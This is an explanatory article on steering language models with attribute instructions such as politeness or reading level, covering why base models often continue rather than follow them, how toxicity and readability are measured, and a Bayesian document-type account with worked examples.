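# Steering Language Models by Prompt Alone: Why Attribute Instructions Often Fail, Especially in Base Models

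## What an attribute instruction is and what it can change

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Users usually care about the manner of the text as well as its subject. For example, a reply to a customer should be polite, and a leaflet for patients should be easy to read. Measurable properties like these are called attributes. The easiest way to change one is to ask for the change in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model to start from. An attribute instruction is a sentence in the prompt that asks for such a change in plain words. OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), included the instruction "continue the sentence in a respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner".

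Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has to continue the text "The waiter had brought the wrong dish again, so I told him". A base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text, might write "that he was useless and I wanted my money back". If someone puts "Please complete the text politely" in front, the base model might produce the same complaint, or it might treat both lines as part of a school worksheet and add a second exercise below them. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training on instructions and responses, might write "that I was sorry to trouble him, but this was not what I had ordered". But it might well have written something nearly as mild without the instruction. An instruction can therefore change little either because the model doesn't follow it, as with the base model here, or because the model would have written much the same thing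 anyway, as with the tuned one.

### How a prompt acts on the output

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score for every token in that vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, write the step as

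P(next token | tokens so far) = softmax(W·h + b)

where h is a list of numbers that the network has computed from the tokens so far, W and b are numbers fixed in training, and the upright bar means "given". The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

Write c for the instruction, x for the input and y for the continuation, the text that the model generates after the prompt. Generation then amounts to drawing y from p(y | c, x), which is a product of one-token steps:

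p(y | c, x) = p(y₁ | c, x) · p(y₂ | c, x, y₁) · p(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) · …

The instruction appears in this formula only to the right of the bar. It changes the text on which the prediction depends, but not the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Activation steering, a rival method, leaves the prompt alone and changes the values the network computes as it generates. Guardieiro and colleagues write the new input as p ⊕ x, the tokens of the instruction p joined to those of x, and Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. Nothing in this notation marks p as a command. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this a general criticism of today's models, which take in instructions and data through a single input channel.

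The effect of an instruction is the difference between p(y | c, x) and p(y | x), the distributions over continuations with and without it. The instruction shifts probability from some continuations to others, but even a clearly worded one may shift little. The shift can grow as the text gets longer, because each sampled token becomes part of the condition for the next. Once the text contains "I was sorry to trouble him", an insult is unlikely with or without the instruction. An insult in the first few words instead makes further insults more likely.

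Sampling settings also affect how much of a shift the reader sees. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared ways to control a model's output, sampling at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.6. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a value of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 60%. If a civil word has a probability of 55% and an insult comes second with 25%, either can be drawn. If an instruction raises the civil word to 62%, the insult can no longer be drawn. After a rise of the same size from 20% to 27%, the insult could still be drawn, and someone reading a few samples might not notice any change.

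### Base models, tuned models and their formats

A base model treats a request as text to continue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training data, whereas a tuned model would answer "Paris". People who work with base models therefore phrase a request as the beginning of the document they want. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) recommends opening with "This is a 1000 word essay on...", as if the essay had already begun, and not with a request to write one.

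*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that the training text of newer base models, such as Llama or Mistral, could have contained the output of other language models. The benchmark therefore treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively uncontaminated. Some of that output may well have been replies that followed instructions, so newer base models may have been trained on examples of instruction following.

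Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on pairs of instructions and responses, and developers often add a stage based on human preferences. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) explains that formatting tokens in the input mark where the instruction ends and the response begins. The full pattern of these tokens, called the chat template, divides a conversation into turns and labels each with a role (system, user or assistant). The system turn comes first and holds the system prompt, which gives standing directions that the user often does not see. The textbook's example is a direction to always reply in the style of a pirate. After the user's message, the template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model's continuation fills that turn. The result is still one flat sequence of tokens, so the formula above still applies. A system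 prompt influences the response because the model was trained on many examples in which responses follow the directions in that position.

Base and tuned models thus receive "Please complete the text politely" in different forms. Macocco and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 and one SmolLM3 model, each in a base and a tuned version. For the base versions, they put the instruction before the input as plain text. For the tuned versions, they put the instruction in the system turn, replacing the usual line about a helpful assistant, and the input in the user turn. Each format suits its model, but a difference between the two sets of results may come from the training, the format or both.

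The format alone can make a large difference. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models, with one to nine billion parameters, on questions that invite a model to talk about itself. It ran the tuned models both with and without the chat template. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of the base models' texts, 36% of the tuned models' texts without the template, and 53% with it. The changed weights therefore account for 24 points of the rise and the template for 17. Claims to have feelings or experiences appeared in 5.5% of the base models' texts, 15% of the tuned models' texts without the template, and 1% with it, so the tuned weights produced more of these claims than the base weights unless the template was present. Another language model scored the texts, and Maczan checked 87 samples by hand. Because nobody had asked the models for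 disclaimers, the experiment shows the effect of format and doesn't test obedience to an attribute instruction.

One remedy is to test both models in both formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of models in a study of how well models predict people's choices in bargaining and similar games. They read the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject" directly from the network instead of sampling. With each model in its usual format, the base version predicted better than its tuned partner in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's chat template. Because the base models kept their advantage when the format was the same, most of it appears to come from the weights, but a comparison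 in the usual formats alone would have nearly doubled the ratio.

Few experiments on attributes go to this trouble, and giving both models the same prompt is not neutral either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used one prompt for all its models, acknowledged that this could unfairly disadvantage the tuned ones, and retested 21 of them with their own templates. Other papers adapt the prompt to the base model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives base models three demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt), on the ground that they do not reliably follow a bare instruction. *SPA* (2026), on synthetic training data, words every prompt in two ways. The version for base models drops the role-play ("You are an assistant…"), states its demands more bluntly, and ends with a header that the output should follow.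 A model that fails with one of these prompt formats may do better with another.

### Four kinds of request

Requests differ as much as models do, and results for one kind often fail to carry over to the next.

A user may want to add a concept or a word to a model's output. Macocco and colleagues prompted for concepts with sentences such as "You are an expert of X", using sixty concepts that included carrots, golf and the kidney. Xu and colleagues also asked for single words, for instance that an enthusiastic reply contain "hooray". Such words rarely appear without an instruction. On a scale from 0 to 4, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 0.00 on sentiment targets of this type without an instruction and 2.57 with one.

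Removing a trait is harder than adding a topic, because the trait must be absent at every token, while a text can count as being about a topic that comes up only now and then. Suppose, as a simplification, that each token has a 1% chance of being a word that makes the text toxic, independently of the others. Then 63% of 100-token texts contain at least one such word. An instruction that halves the chance at every token still leaves 39%. To get below 5%, it must cut the chance at each token to about a twentieth of what it was.

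A third kind of request asks for a change in a given direction, such as more formal, less gloomy or simpler. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) gives typical wordings, such as "Respond formally, using precise and professional language", which it places after the input. The starting point for the change is how the model writes without the instruction. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Gemma scored 1.40 on broad sentiment targets, such as high enthusiasm, without an instruction and 2.87 with one. If a text is already formal, a request for formality can change it less.

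Finally, the user may name a level. This is a stricter demand than a direction, because a model can order its outputs correctly and still miss every requested level, for example by writing at level 6 when the user wanted 3 and at level 9 when the user wanted 8. *GenCtrl* (2026) describes a test in which the user requests a level of formality and, after each miss, says whether the answer was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples, none of the three small models was fully controllable, and all three tended towards formal text.

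These kinds of instruction overlap. "Politely" can mean more courtesy or no insults, and of the ten instructions against toxicity that Macocco and colleagues used, some only ask for a cordial manner while others contain prohibitions. Users also make several requests at once. According to the survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026), prompting is effective for one stylistic trait at a time, but instructions for several traits often conflict, and the output then favours one at the expense of the rest.

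Prompting works well for some requests and some models and poorly for others. Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over all their targets, a plain instruction raised Gemma's combined score for the wanted concept, relevance and fluency from 0.81 to 3.10 out of 4, while the best method that changed the network's activations reached 2.56. All three of their models, however, were tuned. Macocco and colleagues found prompting better than activation steering at adding a topic, but worse than every steering method they tried at removing toxicity. Results can differ even within one model and one kind of request. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Guardieiro and colleagues found that a simple instruction steered answers towards anger or disgust better than changing the activations did, but for joy the instruction did badly and changing the activations did well.

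## How toxicity, readability and the effect of a prompt are measured

To measure an instruction's effect, an experimenter has the model write many texts with the instruction and many without it, scores each text for the attribute, and compares the scores. Changing the inputs, the number of samples, the scorer or the summary statistic can make the same instruction look strong or nearly useless.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its metrics

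The standard test for toxicity is *RealToxicityPrompts*, for which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and cut each one in half. The first half, about twelve tokens on average, is the prompt. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and about 22,000 of the prompts are toxic on their own. The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time. A classifier scores each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

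Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic ones. Toxicity probability is a poor guide to how often a single continuation is toxic, which is what someone who reads one reply would want to know. The toxic fraction measures this as the share of all continuations that are toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports that it is the main toxicity metric of HELM, a public benchmark that uses only five continuations per prompt.

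If each continuation has a chance r of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text among k continuations is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r = 5% and k = 25, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. If an instruction halves the rate to 2.5%, the chance is still 1 − 0.975²⁵, or about 47%. The table shows the same halving from three starting rates.

| Toxic rate per continuation | At least one in 5 | At least one in 25 |
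|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 67% → 41% | 99.6% → 93% |
| 5% → 2.5% | 23% → 12% | 72% → 47% |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 4.9% → 2.5% |

With 25 continuations, an instruction that halves the toxicity of a very toxic model appears to have almost no effect, while the same halving in a mildly toxic model is fully visible. This affects any comparison of base and tuned models, because they usually start from different toxicity rates.

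Real prompts also differ in how often they lead to toxic text. If a tenth of the prompts produce toxic text half the time and the rest never do, the toxic fraction is 5%, as before, but the toxicity probability is 10%. An instruction that halves the rate on the bad prompts lowers the toxic fraction to 2.5% but leaves the toxicity probability at 10%, because 25 samples at a rate of 25% almost always include a toxic one. Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of samples. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

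### Perspective API

Gehman and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, Gehman and colleagues read them as probabilities, so about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is true of hardly any real collection. In a set like Jigsaw's, texts scoring 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. If harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, texts with the same score include nine toxic ones for every 19 harmless ones, so the probability that one is toxic is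 only 32%.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would measure the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5. Expected maximum toxicity averages the highest score for each prompt, so it also measures confidence, although its name suggests a degree of offensiveness.

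Jigsaw built the service for comments in online discussions, and it is less accurate on model output. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with the service's scores on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. The 20-token limit adds errors because it can cut a word short, so a harmless word that begins with "ass" can end the text as an insult.

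Other errors depend on what the text is about and who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues list many such cases in their review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The service flags African-American English too often, and one study found that it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An instruction that makes a model avoid mentioning certain groups or using certain dialects would thus lower the score without making the text more civil. Similarly, Welbl and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text reduced the model's ability to write about marginalised groups, even favourably.

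Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the service, often without announcing it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. When they rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They also rescored the output of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method with the new version and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could therefore have reported a gain of almost ten points for identical text. Results are comparable only if the same version scored all the texts.

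Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to use it to score new continuations. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will help with comparisons to older work.

### Open classifiers and model judges

An obvious replacement is a classifier researchers can download and run themselves. Many are versions of BERT or RoBERTa, older language models that read a whole text at once, trained further on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. Macocco and colleagues, for example, used a RoBERTa classifier that returns only yes or no. A downloaded classifier doesn't change between experiments, but it keeps the faults of its training data. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets and, according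 to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent.

The other replacement is a model judge, a large language model instructed to rate the text. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) built 120 judges from ten models, three prompts and four rating scales, and compared them with human ratings of 521 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings were off by 0.16 points on average, while Detoxify rated the sentences 1.03 points too low and Perspective 0.82 points too low. Part of that gap may come from converting the classifiers' certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, into a severity from 1 to 7. Judges still seem better for measuring degrees of toxicity, provided that their design stays fixed. Changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges rated too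 high on a scale from −3 to 3. No model was reliably the best judge, and GLM-5.3 came first in four designs but ninth in two others. Averaging three judges built on different models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by about a third.

When comparing base and tuned models, it is a more serious problem if the judge makes different mistakes on different models' texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a judge matched human hate speech labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts, but its error rate varied with the model that wrote them. In a smaller sample, there were no mismatches for GPT-5-nano, a recent tuned model. For OPT, an older family of base models from Meta, most mismatches were harmless texts that the judge had called hateful. A judge like this would exaggerate the difference between a base model and a tuned one.

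High agreement can also mislead when nearly every text gets the same label. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges whether answers to requests for advice were refusals, among other questions, and repeated the questions in six languages. One judge gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was 0.00 because almost no answer was a refusal. Similarly, tuned models rarely write toxic text, so a judge that called every text harmless would match human labels almost perfectly. The six judges also gave differing verdicts on rewordings that made an answer more formal or more conversational but kept its content. An instruction to be polite also changes the register of a text, so a judge may react to the register rather than the substance.

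False alarms distort the measured toxicity rate more as true toxicity falls. If a scorer catches every toxic text but also flags 4% of harmless ones, an instruction that cuts the true rate from 5% to 1% cuts the measured rate only from 8.8% to about 5%. A fivefold reduction then looks less than twofold, and most of the texts still flagged are harmless. Welbl and colleagues saw signs of this when they had at least three people rate each continuation in a sample. On average, human and classifier scores fell together as detoxification got stronger, so the classifier was good enough to rank the methods. After the strongest methods, however, the raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high scores.

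### Reading level

Readability has a much simpler scorer. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which dates from work for the US Navy in 1975, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A patient leaflet might contain the sentence "Patients must swallow one tablet daily before consuming any food." It has 10 words and 18 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.8 − 15.59 = 9.55. "Take one tablet each day before you eat any food" has only 13 syllables, so its grade is 3.9 + 15.34 − 15.59 = 3.65. Because it also has 10 words, the drop of nearly six grades comes entirely from using shorter words.

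The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word. "Food any eat you before day each tablet one take" gets the same 3.65 as the unscrambled sentence because the formula ignores word order. "The serf must cede his fief to the liege lord" gets 0.11, below first-grade level, because every word has one syllable. The Dale–Chall formula, which counts words missing from a list of 3,000 that most American fourth-graders know, would probably count "fief" and "liege" as difficult but miss the scrambled order. Flesch–Kincaid grades are also unstable on short texts. One extra syllable adds 1.18 grades to a 10-word sentence but only 0.06 to a 200-word text, so a 20-token continuation is too short for a meaningful grade.

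For people learning a language, teachers often use the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR) instead, which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 for the most advanced. Its levels describe what a learner can understand, so there is no formula for calculating them. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2023), in *Flesch or Fumble?*, trained a classifier to assign levels from more than 150 features of vocabulary, grammar and the links between sentences. It chose the right level for 83.6% of texts. Such a classifier can detect differences that the grade formula doesn't. In the collection of graded texts from which they took their story prompts, the average Flesch–Kincaid grade was 3.3 at level A2 and 9.9 at C2, but nearly the same at B1 and B2, at 6.8 and 6.9.

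### Fluency and the task

A model can get a perfect toxicity score by writing nothing, and an excellent reading grade by writing "I like it. I like it. I like it." An experiment therefore needs at least two more scores, one for whether the text is fluent and one for whether it does what the rest of the prompt asked. A courteous refusal to write a customer's complaint is fluent and polite but fails the task. Welbl and colleagues had raters judge whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the topic and style of the prompt. These scores should stay separate from the attribute score, because a single average can hide that a model became more polite by doing the task less well.

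Many papers use perplexity as a cheap stand-in for fluency. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | tokens before it))

where N is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and lower values are supposed to mean more natural text. Repetition breaks this. Suppose a model writes an eight-token sentence, each token with a probability of 0.1, and then repeats it nine times. The repeats are easy to predict, say with a probability of 0.95 per token, and the perplexity of the whole text drops from 10 to about 1.3. By this measure the useless text is far better than the original sentence. An unusual but well-written sentence, meanwhile, gets a high perplexity because its words are hard to predict.

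Perplexity can be worthless as a measure of fluency. Macocco and colleagues found that it had zero correlation with a judge's fluency scores, while the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. For example, "I like it" repeated three times has 3 different words out of 9, a ratio of 0.33. Longer texts naturally repeat more words, so the ratio is only comparable between texts of similar length. It also can't detect scrambled word order, and people still need to read a sample of the texts.

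### What a fair test needs

Measuring the effect of a prompt first requires running the same model on the same inputs without the instruction. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi had tuned models complete stories with A2 as the target level. FlanT5, a small model from Google, hit the target 85% of the time when the prompt mentioned no level, so a similar score with an instruction would not have shown that the instruction had an effect. Llama 2 went from 28% without a level to 56% with one, which is much better evidence of an effect, although its final score was lower than FlanT5's. Another run with a neutral sentence in place of the instruction would show whether any extra text at the start changes the output, which is a real possibility with base models.

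A test should use several wordings of a prompt and report the spread of results. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi also asked ChatGPT for stories at grade 2. The average grade was 8.8 when the prompt gave no level, 5.2 when it named the grade, and 4.6 when it also named and described the Flesch–Kincaid scale. The measured effect was thus 3.7 or 4.3 grades, depending on the wording. If an experimenter tries ten wordings and picks the best after seeing the results, that result will overstate how well the method works.

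Measuring what instruction tuning contributes requires the base and tuned versions of the same model, ideally with each prompted both in plain text and in the chat template. The number of continuations, their length and the sampling settings must match across conditions. The same version of the scorer should rate every text. Because the scorer's errors may differ between conditions, people should also check some texts from each one without knowing which condition they came from.

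Large samples are needed to detect changes in how often a rare event occurs. With 100 independent continuations per condition, a fall in the toxicity rate from 5% to 2.5% is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2.7 points, and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, the standard error is about 0.85 points, and the fall is almost three times as large. Twenty-five continuations of one prompt provide less information than 25 continuations of different prompts, because a prompt that elicits one toxic text tends to elicit several.

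Finally, the report should give the toxicity rates as well as their ratio. Welbl and colleagues' strongest combination of methods cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts 17-fold compared with the best earlier result, from 0.17 to 0.01. They asked whether improvements at such low levels were meaningful, given the classifier's errors. Ratios and differences can also rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose an instruction reduces the share of toxic texts from 40% to 30% in a base model and from 2% to 1% in its tuned version. It prevents ten times as many toxic texts in the base model, but it removes half of the tuned model's toxicity and only a quarter of the base model's.

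## Why a base model continues an instruction instead of following it

A base model has learned from web pages, books, forum threads and manuals, and it tends to continue a prompt with whatever usually comes next in documents that start that way. An instruction such as "Please complete the text politely" therefore affects it only as a clue about the kind of document. If the instruction seems to come from a language workbook, the model may continue with an unfinished sentence and then another exercise. If it seems to come from a pupil's forum post asking for homework help, the model may continue with a reply, a joke or a complaint about people who post their homework. If it seems to come from a page of sample answers, a polite completion is the most likely continuation, so the model appears to obey even though it is still only predicting what comes next in the document.

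### The prompt as evidence about the document

Let d stand for a type of document. The probability of a continuation y is then an average over the types:

p(y | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) · p(y | d, prompt)

Here p(d | prompt) is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of type d, and p(y | d, prompt) is the probability that such a document would go on with y. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type:

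p(d | prompt) = p(d) · p(prompt | d) ÷ Σ_d′ p(d′) · p(prompt | d′)

Here p(d) is how common documents of type d are in the training data, and p(prompt | d) is how often those documents contain the words of the prompt. An instruction for politeness therefore works to the extent that its words are more common in polite documents than in rude ones. The formula has no term for what the user meant, so a vague phrase that often precedes polite writing may work much better than a clear request that rarely does.

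The claim is only that the network's predictions are roughly what they would be if it stored a list of document types and computed this sum.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two types of document. Compliant documents are civil, as the instruction asks, and continue with toxic text 5% of the time. Hostile documents continue with toxic text 60% of the time. Without an instruction, the two types are equally likely, so the odds of compliant to hostile are 1:1. The instruction is four times as common in compliant documents as in hostile ones, so adding it makes the odds 4:1. The prompt may also contain an opening line that is hostile, which is 20 times as common in hostile documents as in compliant ones. If the instruction and the line occur independently within each type, their effects on the odds multiply.

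| Prompt | Compliant : hostile | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 : 1 | 33% |
| Instruction, neutral text | 4 : 1 | 16% |
| Hostile line | 1 : 20 | 57% |
| Instruction, hostile line | 4 : 20 | 51% |

With neutral text and the instruction, for example, the toxic rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. The instruction multiplies the odds of a compliant document by four, whether it follows neutral text or the hostile line. This halves the toxic rate with neutral text but cuts it by only about a ninth after the hostile line. To bring the rate back to 16% after that line, the instruction would have to be 80 times as common in compliant documents as in non-compliant ones.

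Longer inputs weaken the instruction further. If the text contains five hostile lines, each three times as likely in hostile documents, the odds against a compliant document are 243:1. The instruction then lowers the toxic rate from 59.8% to 59.1%, a drop too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. The example exaggerates the effect, because lines by the same angry writer are not independent. The model's own output also counts as evidence. If the prompt is an instruction and a neutral text but the model happens to begin with a hostile sentence, the rest of the continuation follows the bottom row of the table.

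An instruction also has little effect when the text is already civil. After an opening line that is 20 times more likely to appear in compliant documents, the toxic rate is 7.6% without the instruction and 5.7% with it. The same fourfold change in the odds has its largest effect when the evidence is mixed. In this example, it cannot lower the rate below 5%, because even compliant documents are toxic that often.

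A real prompt could come from more than two types of document, and some of the additional types can make an instruction look more effective than it is. If "Please complete the text politely" makes an angry anecdote less likely and a workbook more likely, the model may write a second exercise about prepositions. This lowers the toxicity score without giving the user a polite continuation.

### Implicit Bayesian inference

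This explanation grew out of research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, an early large base model from OpenAI, assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples in this way. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that this ability comes from ordinary training on long documents. To predict the later sentences of a short biography, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of text it is reading. It can make the same kind of inference from a list of examples. Their equation is the one above, with "concepts" in place of document types and an integral in place of the sum.

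They prove their result for artificial training data. Each document begins with the random choice of a concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of n examples that share one concept, θ*, with a delimiter such as a line break between them, and a final input that needs an answer. In the average over concepts, each wrong concept θ has a weight relative to θ* that is proportional to

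exp(n · r(θ)), where r(θ) = (1/n) · log [ p(prompt | θ) ÷ p(prompt | θ*) ]

If each example is half as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one halves with each example and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten.

The difficulty is that a prompt of this sort looks like no training document. Biographies go from a nationality to an occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such a jump is improbable under every concept, and it may happen to be least improbable under a wrong one. The proof therefore needs a further condition for every wrong concept:

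Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the evidence for θ* over θ that each token in one example provides on average. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the unnatural start and the delimiter. If the condition holds, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. If it fails, Xie and colleagues show under additional assumptions that the error still shrinks as the examples get longer.

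The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly, that θ* was among the concepts in the training data, and that θ* gives every token and every change of hidden state some minimum probability. It covers only prompts made of examples. The averaging formula still applies to an attribute instruction, but the guarantee does not, because it requires the number of examples, n, to go to infinity. An instruction is one short piece of evidence that describes the wanted text without being a sample of it.

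To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 1,000 documents, ten million tokens in all, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. So the networks needed training data with distinct kinds of document, as the theory predicts. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent in training.

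Xie and colleagues also found that in some settings the networks did better with no examples than with a few, and recovered only as the examples accumulated. They suspect that the prompt's unusual structure interferes with the model's predictions at first. An instruction followed by an unrelated story has an unusual structure too. If few training documents contain that combination, adding the instruction could hurt the prediction more than it helps, and a user who writes only one instruction doesn't supply the further evidence that would make up for this.

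Later theorists extended the idea. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) says Wang and colleagues proposed that language models do something like topic modelling, inferring the subject of a text from its words. The survey also reports that, for data from a mixture of N components, the prediction error after a context of length τ is at most log(N)/τ. By that formula, the limit is 50 times as high after a ten-token instruction as after a 500-token passage. The result holds for an idealised mixture, but it fits the worked example, in which a single sentence could not outweigh a long hostile text.

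### Good answers at low probability

If the explanation is right, a base model that fails to follow an instruction may still "know" what a good response would look like. The formula separates the two things. A response to a request has the probability

p(answering document | request) × p(response | answering document, request)

provided that such responses occur only in documents that answer requests. The left factor can be tiny, for instance because most documents with a list of requests go on to the next request. But it is the same for any two responses to the same request, so it cancels when someone compares them. A base model could therefore rank responses correctly and almost never write one.

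*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* measured how often two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, gave the response written for an instruction a higher probability than the response to some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Yet when a model judge compared actual outputs, base Llama-2-7B beat its tuned version in only 2.4% of cases, and base OLMo in 4.7%. OLMo is the more informative case because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its training.

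In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change only the left factor. They trained the base models on 1,030 good responses with the instruction left blank, so the models could learn what responses look like but not which response belongs to which request. Their win rate against instruction-tuned versions still rose to about 43%, where 50% would mean equal quality. This would be hard to explain unless the base models had already learned most of the link between requests and responses.

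The base models' low win rates may somewhat overstate the failure, because the experiment took the most probable token at every step. Suppose 40% of the probability belongs to documents that contain an answer and 60% to documents that contain another question instead. Random sampling would produce an answer in about 40% of texts, but always taking the most probable token could produce none.

The evidence is weaker for attributes such as politeness. A response about tiramisu shares many words with a request for a tiramisu recipe, so a model can prefer it to a response about tax returns without having learned much about instructions. A test of politeness would have to compare a polite and a rude continuation of the same text. A base model could match recipes to requests well and still barely prefer the polite continuation after "Please complete the text politely".

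### Wording the prompt as a document

If this explanation is right, instructions should fail most often when the input contradicts them, as the hostile line does in the worked example. A prompt should also work better if it reads like the beginning of a document that would naturally contain the wanted text. The next section looks at the first prediction using measured toxicity, where researchers can compare toxic and harmless prompts.

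Suppose the user replaces the instruction with the heading "Our readers' most courteous letters of complaint", and this heading is 100 times as common in compliant documents as in hostile ones. After the hostile line, the odds are then 100 to 20 in favor of a compliant document, and the toxic rate is about 14%, compared with 51% for the plain instruction. The heading lowers the rate without containing any request, because it rarely appears above a page of insults.

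The usual advice for base models is to write the start of the wanted document instead of a request. This follows the same logic, but it is only a rule of thumb. The base-model prompts in *SPA* differ from its other prompts in several ways, so if they worked better, we could not tell how much of the improvement came from the document framing.

Framing can also change attributes other than the intended one. A heading that introduces courteous letters makes everything typical of such letters more likely, so the output will probably also be longer, more formal and about consumer goods. An experimenter who measured only toxicity would miss these changes, though they would be obvious to a user who wanted a short, polite sentence about a waiter.

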